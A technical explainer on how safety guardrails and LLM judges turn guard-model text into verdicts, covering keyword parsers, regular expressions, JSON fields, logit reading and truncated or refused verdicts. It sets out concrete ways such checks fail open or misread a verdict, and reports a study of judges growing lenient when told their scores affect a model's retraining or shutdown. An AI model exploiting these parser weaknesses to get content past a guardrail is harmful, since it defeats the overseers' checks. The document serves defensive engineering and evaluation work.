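# Safety guardrails that depend on parsing model output, and how they fail

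## How a guardrail reads a model's output

A guardrail is a check outside a language model that can block, change or escalate the model's input, output or actions. Companies that run chatbots add guardrails because training a model to behave well makes bad output rarer but doesn't rule it out. Many guardrails are themselves language models, which answer in text, so an ordinary program has to read the answer and turn it into a decision. The whole check depends on this program, which may be only a few lines long.

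*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail G that checks the output y a main model M produces from a prompt x. G returns either y unchanged or nothing. The paper compares three ways of building G. In the first, a model provider's moderation service gives y a risk score, and G withholds y if the score passes a threshold. In the second, a small classifier, which labels text rather than generating it, estimates the probability that y is harmful, and G again applies a threshold. In the third, a second large language model, M_g, receives y with an instruction e, and G releases y if M_g(e, y) = ACCEPT.

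A program can compare scores and probabilities with a threshold directly because they are numbers. But the second language model's answer is a string of characters, so the equals sign in that last condition stands for software that has to decide whether the string amounts to ACCEPT.

A language model used as a guardrail is called a guard model, and its decision (safe, unsafe or a score) is its verdict. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that neural-network guardrails for AI agents, which are models that act through other software, most often use a separate model to judge inputs, outputs or proposed actions. In a critique layer, the model's task is less strictly defined. It comments on a draft or scores it, and a program acts on the result, perhaps by asking for a rewrite when the score is low. Like a guard model, a critique layer relies on hidden software to parse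 the model's output before the program can act on it.

### One message through the chain

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source library for adding checks to chatbots. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes a small, complete example of how such a check works. Suppose the chatbot has written a reply that the user has not yet seen.

The library first copies the reply into a prompt template. In the simplest version the template holds a label, the reply, a question asking whether this output is illegal, unethical or harmful to any person, and a request to answer yes or no. The guard model receives the whole thing as one text. (The guard can be the same kind of general-purpose model as the chatbot. NVIDIA suggests a purpose-built one if the general model does not follow the prompt reliably.)

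The guard then generates its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of token t is exp(z_t) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens, where z_t is the logit of t. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats. The result is a string that should be "yes" or "no" but may be something else.

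The parser then turns the model's output string into a value the program can act on, in this case true or false. Even this simple step can go wrong, because "yes" means the reply should be blocked, while the function that wraps the check returns True when the reply should be allowed, so a "yes" has to become False.

A short rule maps that value to an action. If the reply is not allowed, the bot sends a refusal ("I'm sorry, I can't respond to that") and stops. Otherwise the conversation continues with the chatbot's original reply, and the guard's own text is not used again after parsing. Some guardrails can also edit the reply before the user sees it, for example by removing sensitive data, as NVIDIA's *The Guardrails Process* notes.

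Parsing matters at two places in this chain. Software has to parse the guard's verdict, and the application also parses the guarded output, with its own code and for its own purposes. The second step is easier to overlook. If the output is a chat reply for a person, the application may do little more than format it. If the output is a tool call, meaning structured text that a model uses to trigger an action in other software, such as deleting a file, a program will parse it and act on the result. The tool's parser may interpret the text differently from the guard that approved it.

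Sometimes the parser finds no verdict because the guard wrote nothing or wrote something unexpected. The program must then either block the content, which is called failing closed, or let it through, which is called failing open. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open as falling back, on an error, to a state less secure than others that were available. MITRE attributes the habit to a wish to keep products working and support costs low, which is understandable but a poor reason for a safety check to fail open. NVIDIA's self-check, with its default parser, treats an empty answer as unsafe and blocks the content.

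### Three published verdict formats

Purpose-built guard models usually report more than a yes-or-no verdict, and their developers use different output formats.

Meta's Llama Guard is the oldest of the three formats below. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on conversations that Meta's in-house testers had labelled. The model's input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, whose messages to check, the conversation, and the required output format. The first line of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories by code. Each verdict word is a single token in the model's vocabulary, so a program can also get a score from the probability of the first token without parsing the text.

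The format has changed slightly since 2023, when the codes began with the letter O. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which covers the newer Llama Guard 4, uses S1 to S14. Meta also notes that the tags separating the categories from the conversation in the prompt are normal text, not special tokens. The model therefore has to rely on wording alone to separate the policy from the material it is judging.

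NVIDIA's NemoGuard models output JSON, a text format that puts named fields and their values between braces. The description of *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) lists three fields. "User Safety" is required, "Response Safety" appears only if the conversation contains a reply to judge, and "Safety Categories" appears only if something was unsafe. This list serves as an informal schema. A schema is normally a formal description of the fields, types and values that an output may have. Some systems enforce a schema during generation by making it impossible to pick tokens that would break it. For this model, the schema is only a request in the prompt, along with an instruction to write nothing besides the JSON.

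The third format also comes from NVIDIA. *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes a smaller model that applies whatever policy the operator writes, such as a ban on financial advice, and answers in two labelled lines. In one mode, the model first writes its reasoning between a pair of markers.

| | Llama Guard | NemoGuard JSON | Two-line format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published example | `unsafe`, then `S1,S2` on the next line | `{"User Safety": "unsafe", "Response Safety": "safe", "Safety Categories": "guns and illegal weapons"}` | `Prompt harm: harmful`, then `Response harm: unharmful` on the next line |
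| Verdicts in one answer | One, on the last message from the user or from the chatbot | One on the user's message, and one on the reply if there is a reply | One on the prompt and one on the reply |
| If there is no reply to judge | The prompt asks about the user instead | The field is absent | The prompt asks for the value "None" |
| Categories | Codes | Names | Not reported |
| Text before the verdict | None | None | Reasoning, in one mode |

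All three formats carry roughly the same information, and a person could read any of them at a glance, but a program needs exact rules for each. Code for Llama Guard has to read the first line. Code for the JSON format has to pick the right field and handle fields that are sometimes missing. Code for the two-line format has to discard the reasoning, which may contain the words "harmful" and "unharmful", and then find a label whose capitalization varies even within NVIDIA's own description, which has both "Response harm" and "Response Harm".

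NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* has separate functions for NVIDIA's own two formats, and each function reduces the answer to true or false, sometimes with a list of violations. The category field is named "Violated Categories" in the reference for the JSON parsers but "Safety Categories" in the 2025 model's description. The verdict fields have the same names in both places, so a program that looked only for the older category name would still block the right content but would lose the list of violated categories.

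The operator has to match the parser to the model. In NVIDIA's *Content Safety* instructions, the guard model, the prompt and the output parser are separate entries in the configuration, and the parser is required. In an example from NVIDIA's *Content Safety with Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B*, the prompt describes the two-line output format in English, and a few lines later the same file names the function that will read that output. Whoever edits the file has to make sure the description and the function agree.

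### Parsers, stated or not

Security researchers worried about this kind of code long before guard models existed. Their approach is called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) summarizes it as three requirements for a program's input. A grammar should define exactly which inputs are acceptable, the grammar should be as simple as possible, and a dedicated parser should validate the whole input before any other code processes it.

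Such strictness is needed because parsing happens whether or not anyone planned it. *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues, 2017) opens with "Programs are full of parsers" and argues that any statement that touches input may be doing some parsing. On this view, a line of code that only looks for the word "unsafe" in a guard's answer is a parser. Its grammar, which nobody wrote down, accepts every string, and a string means "block" if it contains "unsafe".

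In the grammar that Meta's format implies, an answer is either `safe`, or `unsafe` followed by a line break and one or more category codes separated by commas. A strict parser for this takes a few minutes to write. The LangSec approach would also require the parser to reject everything else. The guard model's training makes answers in this format likely but, in ordinary generation, doesn't guarantee them.

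Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that 35 of them would not have occurred if the library had followed LangSec principles for handling input. The reviewers advocate LangSec, and decoding complex binary messages is very different from a yes-or-no check, so the result doesn't show how often guardrails fail. But it suggests that input handling needs deliberate attention even when competent people write the code.

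The LangSec term for the problem at the second reading point is a parser differential, which means that two programs read the same text as different things. Momot and colleagues give the example of Master Key, a set of flaws in Android. When a phone installed an app, one component checked the cryptographic signature on the package and another unpacked and installed it. The two components read the package's contents differently, so an attacker could have one set of contents verified and a different set installed. The eventual fix included using the same parser in both places. MITRE's *Interpretation Conflict* describes this type of weakness more generally, as one product handling inputs or steps differently from another and acting incorrectly based on what it takes the other's state to be.

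A guardrail has the same layout as the Android installer, with the guard model as the verifier and the application as the component that does the work. The Android remedy is hard to apply to guardrails. Momot and colleagues explain that a program can decide whether two grammars describe the same language only if the grammars are fairly simple (deterministic context-free, roughly the level of JSON). A guard model has no written grammar to compare, so nobody can prove that it reads a tool call the way the tool does.

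### Misjudged or misread

One reason a guardrail lets harmful content through is that the guard model fails to recognise it. NVIDIA warns that its reasoning guard can miss harmful content in categories that had little training data, and that it can also flag harmless content. It says the model should not be relied on alone to make decisions.

A program can also misread a correct verdict from the guard. In the example behind the JSON in the table, a user asks in Hindi for help getting an AK-47 for self-defence, and the chatbot declines and suggests legal alternatives. The guard correctly labels the request unsafe and the reply safe. If a program checked the user field when deciding whether to show the reply, it would suppress a good refusal.

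Misreading in the other direction, so that unsafe content passes, is more dangerous. Mozilla.ai offers a library that puts many guard models behind one interface. According to its page on *Llama Guard*, content counts as valid unless the generated text contains "unsafe". If the guard correctly flagged something in other words, this rule would pass the content. That should be rare because Llama Guard was trained on the exact format. But the rule would routinely pass flagged content if it were applied to the two-line format, where the word for bad content is "harmful". The meaning of "yes" also varies between checks. In NeMo Guardrails, a "yes" from the output check means that the content should be blocked, but a "yes" from the fact check means that it is fine, so NVIDIA inverts the shared parser's result for the fact check.

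The usual measurements do not separate these errors. Kuamr and colleagues define residual risk as the probability that the guardrail accepts an output, given that the output is harmful. Once there is a parser in the chain, that probability is a sum of three parts:

- the guard wrote "safe", and the program read "safe";
- the guard wrote "unsafe", and the program read "safe";
- the program found no usable verdict, and its fallback was to accept.

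Only the first part is a failure of judgement, which a better guard model would reduce. Retraining may not reduce the other two, but a few lines of code may remove them. Harmless content that a guardrail blocks can be split the same way.

Published scores mostly measure the guard model and its parser together. Mozilla.ai reports F1 scores for Llama Guard of 0.84 on a moderation dataset from OpenAI and 0.76 on one called Aegis. F1 combines how many harmful items a check catches with how many of its alarms are right. These scores appear to be based on the library's own valid-or-not value, and if so, they reflect the parser's errors as well as the model's. To find out which one caused a given error, someone has to read the guard's raw output, which Mozilla.ai's library keeps in a field called `explanation`.

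## Extracting a verdict from text and from token probabilities

The loosest way to extract a verdict from a guard model's answer is to search for a word anywhere in it. Stricter parsers require a pattern or a named field, and some systems have another language model interpret the answer. A program can also ignore the written answer and compare the probabilities the guard gave to its two possible labels. Much of the public evidence on these methods comes from LLM judges, language models that researchers use to label or grade other models' outputs. Their verdicts go through the same kind of code as guards' verdicts, and several research teams have published their parsers along with the bugs they found.

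### Keyword search

NeMo Guardrails has a general-purpose parser called `is_content_safe`, which NVIDIA offers to operators who don't want to write their own. Its documented rule has three lines:

- an answer that includes "safe" counts as safe;
- an answer that includes "unsafe" or "yes" counts as unsafe;
- an answer that includes "no" counts as safe.

The word "unsafe" contains "safe", so an answer of "unsafe" satisfies both of the first two lines. The documentation doesn't state which test runs first, or whether a keyword has to be a whole word. A program that tested for "safe" first and accepted it inside longer words would pass everything the guard flagged as "unsafe". Testing for "unsafe" first avoids this. NVIDIA's code may well do that, but a developer who rebuilt the parser from the documentation would have to notice the problem on their own.

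*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on whether small models abandon their answers when a user pushes back. A judge labelled each transcript CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR, and the parser looked for CORRECT first. Since INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the parser recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The first run gave 190 correct, 0 incorrect, 10 retracted and 0 unclear, which meant that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had initially answered every trivia question correctly. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had already read transcripts with wrong answers. They recommend checking any judge's results for impossible values before trusting the labels. This is good advice, but the check would probably miss a bug that misread one verdict in twenty, because the results would look believable.

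The order of the tests is only part of the difficulty. Here is NVIDIA's documented rule applied to five answers a guard might plausibly write, under three interpretations of what the documentation leaves unspecified.

| Guard's answer | What it means | "safe" tested first | "unsafe" and "yes" tested first | "unsafe" and "yes" first, whole words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe. | unsafe | safe (wrong) | unsafe | unsafe |
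| Yes. The request breaks the safety policy. | unsafe | safe (wrong) | unsafe | unsafe |
| No. The user asks about yesterday's match. | safe | unsafe (wrong) | unsafe (wrong) | safe |
| This is not safe. | unsafe | safe (wrong) | safe (wrong) | safe (wrong) |
| No. The reply contains nothing unsafe. | safe | safe | unsafe (wrong) | unsafe (wrong) |

The second and third answers cause trouble because "safety" contains "safe" and "yesterday" contains "yes". Requiring whole words fixes both. The last two answers are negations, which keyword search can't handle in general. "This is not safe" is read as safe whatever the order of the tests, because it contains neither of the words that mean "block". This kind of error is more dangerous because it lets flagged content through.

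None of this matters if the guard answers in one word, as many do. But NVIDIA's own example for this parser uses ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google. The prompt asks for "Yes" or "No" followed by step-by-step reasoning, so the parser has the whole explanation to search.

A length limit used to keep most of that text from reaching the parser. In version 0.18 of the library, NVIDIA limited the guard to three tokens by default, so the parser would receive little more than the opening "Yes" or "No". The default is now 1,024 tokens. Guards that reason before answering need a higher limit, because a low one can cut them off before they reach a verdict. But when a guard answers first and then explains, the higher limit gives a keyword search far more text in which to match the wrong word.

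### Why "yes" means two things

"Yes" has opposite meanings in NeMo Guardrails' output check and fact check. The output check's prompt asks the model whether a reply is harmful. The fact check's prompt, according to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, gives the model some evidence and the chatbot's reply and asks whether the evidence entails the reply. `is_content_safe` always treats "yes" as unsafe, so the fact check inverts its result.

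NVIDIA's explanation of the inversion contains a mistake. According to the reference page, the function returns True for safe content, but the page's fact-check example treats False as safe and converts False to a score of 0.0 and True to 1.0. The fact check blocks any reply that scores below 0.5. If a developer followed the example literally, a well-supported reply would get a "yes", the parser would return False, and the program would block the reply for scoring 0.0. An unsupported reply would get a "no" and a score of 1.0, and the program would allow it. The inversion that NVIDIA says it intends gives the right scores, so the error is probably in the explanation and not in the product.

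The parser counts an empty answer as unsafe. The fact check inverts the parser's result, which would turn an empty answer into "accurate". NVIDIA therefore added a separate rule that gives empty answers a score of 0.0.

The values True and False caused a similar problem later in the process. In version 0.18, the parser returned True when the content was safe, and the next function stored that value under the name "allowed". A third function then flipped it, so that True meant "block". NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.self_check.facts.actions* describes a similar function for the fact check, which returns True when the score is too low. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 removed the general mechanism for these conversions, and checks can now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the content. A programmer is less likely to reverse the word "block" by accident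 than a bare True, but the program still has to determine what the guard's "yes" means.

### Regular expressions

A regular expression is a pattern that text has to match, such as the word "verdict", then a colon, then either "safe" or "unsafe". It can require whole words, a certain position, or certain text before or after the match, so it can avoid some of the errors in the table.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses a sequence of patterns to extract the judge's verdict on whether a solution is correct. The parser looks first for a verdict inside a LaTeX box, then in bold, then after a label such as "verdict:". If those fail, it tries the first word or line, then sentence templates such as "the solution is ...". As a last resort, it takes the final occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. This last pattern matches "correct" only if the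 letters "in" don't come directly before it, which prevents the bug that produced 190 correct answers. It doesn't handle negation, so "not correct" would count as correct if none of the earlier patterns caught it.

When several keywords match at the same step, SLMJury's parser takes the last one, because a model's final statement is assumed to be its real verdict. This makes sense for a judge that reasons before concluding, but it would be a poor choice for the ShieldGemma prompt, where the verdict comes first and the explanation may then mention the opposite word.

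*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, uses a stricter parser. Its judges choose between response A, response B and a tie. The parser rejects missing, ambiguous and conflicting verdicts and never infers a verdict from free text. It also rejects an answer such as "A/B/Tie", where the judge has copied the list of options from its instructions without picking one. A looser parser could easily extract a verdict from that answer. The stricter rules leave more answers without a usable verdict.

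How often parsing fails depends on the model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often regular expressions failed to extract an answer on standard question-answering tests. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test, they failed 1.3% of the time for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 47.4% of the time for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On an easy science test, they failed 98.7% of the time for one 1.7-billion-parameter model. These were exam answers, and a guard trained to give safety verdicts in a fixed format should do much better, but the spread is a good reason to retest a parser whenever the model changes.

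### Fixed fields

When the verdict has a fixed field, the parser can ignore the rest of the output, so the word "unsafe" in a guard's explanation doesn't affect the result. NVIDIA's parser for the two-line format looks up a field by name, such as "Prompt harm", and returns its value. If the lookup fails, the parser returns "harmful".

The choice of labels still matters. "Unharmful" contains "harmful", so a careless search in this format would tend to block harmless content, the reverse of the problem with "safe" and "unsafe". Mozilla.ai's page on *gpt-oss-safeguard*, an OpenAI guard model, describes a wrapper that avoids this overlap by instructing the model to end its reply with either VIOLATION or SAFE. Neither word contains the other, and the parser can look for the verdict at the end of the reply.

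Developers disagree about whether the verdict should come before or after the explanation. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard to write its safety label first, then the violated categories, then a critique. Operators who want speed can take the label and skip the rest. *SentGuard* (2026) uses a similar order because its guard checks a chatbot's reply while the chatbot is still writing it, and the system needs a decision before the full explanation is ready. SentGuard's label can also be "uncertain", so a parser built for two values would need a rule to handle it. OpenAI's guard reasons first, so its verdict comes at the end.

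Putting the verdict last can make it harder to extract. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) compared four formats: a verdict after an explanation, a verdict in double brackets anywhere in the text, JSON with other text around it, and JSON alone. The researchers measured only whether each judge followed the format, not whether its verdict was correct. Asking for the verdict at the end produced inconsistent results. The researchers made their parser more tolerant so that they wouldn't have to drop a leading model over small formatting errors. That is reasonable in an experiment, but each deviation a parser is changed to accept adds an interpretation that somebody should check.

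Guards trained for a format don't always keep to it either. Wen and colleagues found that Llama Guard models occasionally gave no definite classification. A new model can also bring a new format, and NVIDIA's 0.24.1 release lists a fix for parsing answers from its Nemotron 3.5 guard. A later section covers systems that enforce the fields during generation.

### A second model as reader

A language model used as the parser can read "this is not safe" correctly without a special pattern, but it may classify the case itself instead of reporting the guard's verdict.

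*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) gives the clearest evidence on how much a second model adds to simple parsing. Various models judged whether pieces of code were vulnerable, and three other models then read each full analysis and extracted the verdict. In the ordinary case, where an analysis had an explicit verdict line, the three readers nearly always reported the verdict on that line, so they added very little to parsing. The median agreement per model was 99.9% for two of the readers and 96.8% for the third.

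One exception was a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, modified to stop it refusing requests, which wrote "vulnerable" for both pieces of code in 99% of the test's pairs. The readers agreed with its verdict line only 63 to 66% of the time, and their readings raised its score, the share of pairs in which it got both pieces right, from 0.006 to between 0.16 and 0.18. The readers saw the whole analysis and seem to have often followed it when it conflicted with the final line. That may be a fairer measure of the model's ability, but in a guardrail it would mean that the program acted on a verdict different from the one in the guard's final line.

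About 5,200 samples per reader had no verdict line. The readers called 44 to 57% of these "vulnerable" and 43 to 55% "not vulnerable", and gave no answer for only 0.2 to 0.3%. So they almost always produced a verdict where the original model had not clearly stated one, and the result depended on the reader.

### A cascade with full coverage

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, combined most of these methods in one parser. They tested whether judges become more lenient when told that their verdicts have consequences for the model under review. Three judge models assessed each of 1,520 chatbot responses under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgements. One set was neutral. The others added that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to shutdown, or that high scores would lead to wide deployment.

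The prompt asked for a verdict line with SAFE or UNSAFE, a score from 1 to 5, and a one-sentence reason. The parser then went through four stages and stopped at the first that gave a result:

1. It searched the verdict line for UNSAFE and then for SAFE, ignoring capitalization.
2. It tried regular expressions for variants such as "not safe", "is unsafe" and "deemed safe".
3. It used the score, with 1 or 2 counting as unsafe and 4 or 5 as safe. A 3 left the case open.
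4. It sent the raw text to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for a binary classification.

Gupta and colleagues report that the cascade parsed all 18,240 judgements. This figure measures coverage, the share of outputs from which the parser extracted a value, and would be the same even if many of those values were wrong. Coverage was almost certain to be high because the last stage asks a model to choose one of two answers, and the vulnerability study found that models rarely decline to choose.

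The order of the stages can also cause misreadings. If a judge wrote "Verdict: not safe", the first stage would find SAFE, and the second stage's pattern for "not safe" would never run. If a judge copied the line "SAFE / UNSAFE" from its instructions, the first stage would record UNSAFE, whereas PRIMEAPE's parser discards such unfilled templates. The third stage treats a high score as safe, but the prompt doesn't define the score, so a judge could use 5 for the most harmful responses. All of these outputs would count as parsed.

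Suppose the parser records a fraction a of unsafe verdicts as safe, and a fraction b of safe verdicts as unsafe. If the judge's true rate of unsafe verdicts is p, the measured rate is (1 − a)p + b(1 − p). As long as a and b are the same under both sets of instructions, the measured difference is (1 − a − b) times the true difference, so a small, constant error rate makes the effect look a little weaker than it is. But if the instructions change how judges phrase their verdicts, a and b could differ between the two sets, and the parser could create a spurious difference.

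The largest shift in the paper's main results came from a version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses under neutral instructions and 23.3% when told about deployment. With 150 responses in that group, the difference is about 15 verdicts. There is no sign that parsing errors account for them, and judges from different model families shifted in the same direction. But ruling out parsing errors would require checking the parser's accuracy on a hand-read sample, because 100% coverage doesn't show that the verdicts were read correctly.

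The coverage figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed results. The paper states that no judgement needed to be excluded, but for one of the three datasets, the results list only 9 to 13 DeepSeek-R1 judgements per group instead of the planned 80, and omit two of the four response types.

### Comparing label logits

All the methods so far start from text that the model has finished writing. Logit reading instead compares the guard's logits, its raw token scores, for the two labels at the point where the verdict should appear. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The guard blocks if the label for unsafe has a higher logit than the label for safe.

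The method takes one pass through the model and generates no text. It also gives a score, the unsafe label's share of the two labels' combined probability. This share is 1 / (1 + exp(z_s − z_u)), where z_u and z_s are the logits of the unsafe and safe labels. The operator can block when the share exceeds 0.5, which is the same as comparing the logits, or choose a lower threshold to catch more unsafe content. Negations, explanations and capital letters in the rest of the answer don't affect the score.

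But the program has to read the probabilities at the position where the guard writes its verdict. Zhang and colleagues initially read the logits at the first position of the answer. One of their guards writes two newlines before its verdict, so at that position almost all the probability was on a newline and almost none on either label. Comparing the two labels still returned "safe" every time, so they measured a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything.

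Suppose, for example, that at the first position the newline has a probability of 0.999996, "safe" has 0.000003 and "unsafe" has 0.000001. The unsafe label's share of the pair is 0.25, so the program lets the prompt through. Two tokens later, where the guard gives its verdict, "unsafe" might have 0.97 and "safe" 0.03. The share depends only on the difference between the two labels' logits, so it doesn't show whether the labels hold nearly all the probability or a few millionths of it. A text parser that read only the two newlines would at least have found no keyword.

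The paper's appendix identifies the guard with the newlines as Llama Guard 3. WildGuard has much the same problem, because its answer begins with "Harmful request:" before the label. The original Llama Guard paper took its score from the first token, so code based on that description could fail in this way on Llama Guard 3.

Zhang and colleagues address this by reporting the label mass, which is the probability of "safe" plus the probability of "unsafe" at the position where the program reads them. It should be close to 1. If it isn't, they treat the run as a format failure, not a finding about the guard. In the invented example, the label mass is 0.000004 at the wrong position and 1.00 at the right one, so the check would catch the error.

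They report the mean label mass for each run, which is enough to reveal a wrong position that affects every prompt but can hide rarer failures. If the guard began its answer differently on 2% of prompts, the mean could still be about 0.98. A deployed guardrail could check the label mass on every prompt and treat a low value as a missing verdict.

The program also has to look up the right tokens. Many tokenizers, which split text into tokens, have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, and Zhang and colleagues had to use the versions with the space. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examined judges that answer YES or NO and found that if a program accepts any token that begins like "no", 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 count as a NO, including " not" and " November". In practice, this loose rule made almost no difference. Across six comparisons, its AUROC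 (the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one) differed from that of exact matching by at most about 0.001. Stray tokens like " November" presumably had very little probability at that point in the answer. The researchers also recalculated every stored probability as a check and found an outdated file that all their other safeguards had missed.

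### When the logits are right and the verdict is wrong

Even at the right position, the probabilities may be less informative than they seem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that could choose among four verdicts, including one that the evidence conflicts. The judges chose that verdict too rarely, and the researchers hoped the probabilities would show whether it had been a close second.

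They first asked for a single letter. The main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and fragments of words, while the other three verdict letters had log probabilities between −24 and −30, or less than one in ten billion. They then returned to the normal JSON answer and read the probabilities at the start of the verdict field. In that format the judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, so it had already stated a conclusion, and the verdict token merely copied it. A probability near 1 at that point shows that the label matches the reasoning, but it is poor evidence of how confident the model was in the conclusion, so a threshold on it would give an operator little control. Guards that write the label first don't have this particular problem.

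The label-mass check can show that the program read the guard's verdict properly, but not that the verdict was correct. Zhang and colleagues examined incorrect verdicts in their main experiment. They disguised 100 harmful prompts in 19 ways and tested, for each prompt that got through, whether the guard had failed to register the harmful content or had registered it and answered "safe" anyway. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the guard's internal activations. The training used only undisguised prompts, and they then applied the probe to the disguised ones.

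Much of the work went into making sure the probe was detecting harmful content. The harmful prompts were longer on average, 86 characters against 74, so a probe could do fairly well from length alone. It could also recognise a disguised prompt if it had already seen the undisguised version. The probe's results would have passed an ordinary significance test for 17 of the 19 disguises on Llama Guard 3 and 12 on WildGuard. After the researchers controlled for these problems, 3 disguises were left on Llama Guard 3 and 4 on WildGuard. They excluded one of WildGuard's 4 because of how that guard reacted to harmless text.

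The clearest result came from a disguise that changes how the text is encoded but leaves its content recoverable. Llama Guard 3 blocked 83 of the 100 harmful prompts in this form, and WildGuard blocked 71. Llama Guard 3 let through about 8 per 100 prompts even though the probe found harmful content in its activations, and WildGuard let through about 7. These are averages over 200 random splits of the prompts, and individual splits ranged from 2 to 16 for Llama Guard 3 and from 2 to 14 for WildGuard. Training the probe on the same prompts it scored would have raised the figures to 17 and 23.

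The numbers are small, and they cover two guards and one set of English prompts. The experiment also does not prove that a guard could have used the information when it chose its label. Testing this would require altering the relevant activations and checking whether the verdict changed, which the researchers name as their next step. Whatever the cause, even a perfect parser would have let these prompts through, because the "safe" label had the higher logit at the correct position.

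## Missing, truncated and malformed verdicts

A parse failure occurs when a guard's output contains no verdict that the program can read. The guard may have run out of tokens, refused the task, departed from the required format, or put its answer in a field that the program doesn't check. The program must still handle the message, so it uses a default verdict that a developer chose in advance. Published failure rates range from zero in tens of thousands of outputs to more than 75%, and some of the highest came from a single bad setting.

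### Truncated answers

A guard that reasons first can hit its token limit before it reaches a verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how often LLM judges give different verdicts on identical inputs. In a pilot, two judges compared two chatbots' answers to 80 prompts, ten times each, and had to finish with A, B or tie. The limit was 4,096 tokens, and a normal explanation takes a few hundred. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no readable verdict in about 24% of its calls, while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always gave one.

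Ayyagari thinks the judge got stuck repeating itself because the pilot had cut its reasoning allowance to 128 tokens, the minimum the model accepts. The 24% is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves with its normal settings, but it does show that one cost-saving choice can lose about a quarter of the verdicts.

Ayyagari found no identifiable group of prompts behind the failures, but they don't look evenly spread. If every call had independently failed 24% of the time, only about 27% of the items would have had nine or ten readable verdicts out of ten. But most did, and one item failed all ten times. Some inputs seem to have been much more likely to fail than others, which makes retrying a less reliable fix.

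NVIDIA warns that a reasoning guard can use up its token limit and return empty content with a finish reason of "length". NeMo Guardrails then logs a warning and passes the empty output to its parsers, which typically treat it as unsafe. In that case the user gets an ordinary refusal, and the operator has to check the log to learn that the guard returned no verdict.

Empty output is easy to detect. Truncated output is harder to detect when the reasoning and the answer share a field, because a keyword search may well find "safe" or "harmful" in the unfinished reasoning. The program would then act on a verdict the guard never gave, without registering a failure. Checking the finish reason before parsing would catch both cases.

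Models can also stop early without reaching any limit. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) trained a small local judge to grade how safely chatbots respond to people in distress. When they compressed its weights to about four bits each to save memory, about 16% of its outputs stopped in the middle of the JSON because the model produced its end marker too soon. At eight bits, 99.7% of outputs were clean. Operators often compress models to make them cheaper to run, so a guard that passed its tests before compression needs to be tested again afterwards.

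Another cause is the stop sequence, a string that makes the software halt generation when the model produces it. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one that stopped generation at the first newline. Qwen3.6 wrote a newline in its reasoning before giving an answer, so its outputs were empty. Letting the model finish, with enough tokens for its reasoning, and removing that reasoning before extracting the answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Stopping at the first newline would also prevent Llama Guard 3 from ever returning a verdict, because it writes two newlines first.

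### Judges that refuse

A model can also decline to judge. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe a small Brazilian Portuguese model and its safety training. They used Anthropic's Claude to score several models' answers on a benchmark with six safety prompts. On two of the six, Claude refused to score any model's answer, whatever it said.

The refusals came back with HTTP code 200, which means the request succeeded, so they raised no error. The reporting code averaged the four scores it had without indicating that two were missing. Menezes and colleagues searched their project's older reports and found the same gap in all eight result files from this benchmark.

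On the four prompts that Claude scored, the Manacá model averaged 9.00 out of 10 and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. If each model's two missing scores could have been anything from 1 to 10, Manacá's average over all six prompts would lie between 6.3 and 9.3, and Tucano2-qwen's between 6.8 and 9.8. These ranges overlap, so the published averages can't rank the two models. Menezes and colleagues also warn against reading much into so few items.

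In a guardrail, refusals are worse than random failures because they are most likely on the content the guard is supposed to catch. A loose parser can also count a refusal as a safe verdict. With NVIDIA's keyword rule, "I cannot assess this content" would count as safe if the parser matched inside longer words, because "cannot" contains "no". Guard models trained specifically to classify harmful text should refuse less often.

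### Lost formats and missing fields

Small general-purpose models often can't keep to a complicated format. Keeman and Keeman tested seven open-weight models as judges before choosing one to train. Each had to reason about a chatbot's reply and then write its scores as JSON. The researchers gave them the same prompt, parser and number of retries as the leading commercial models, but could parse only 22% of the items from Llama 3.1 8B, 47% from Mistral Nemo and 56% from Gemma 2 9B.

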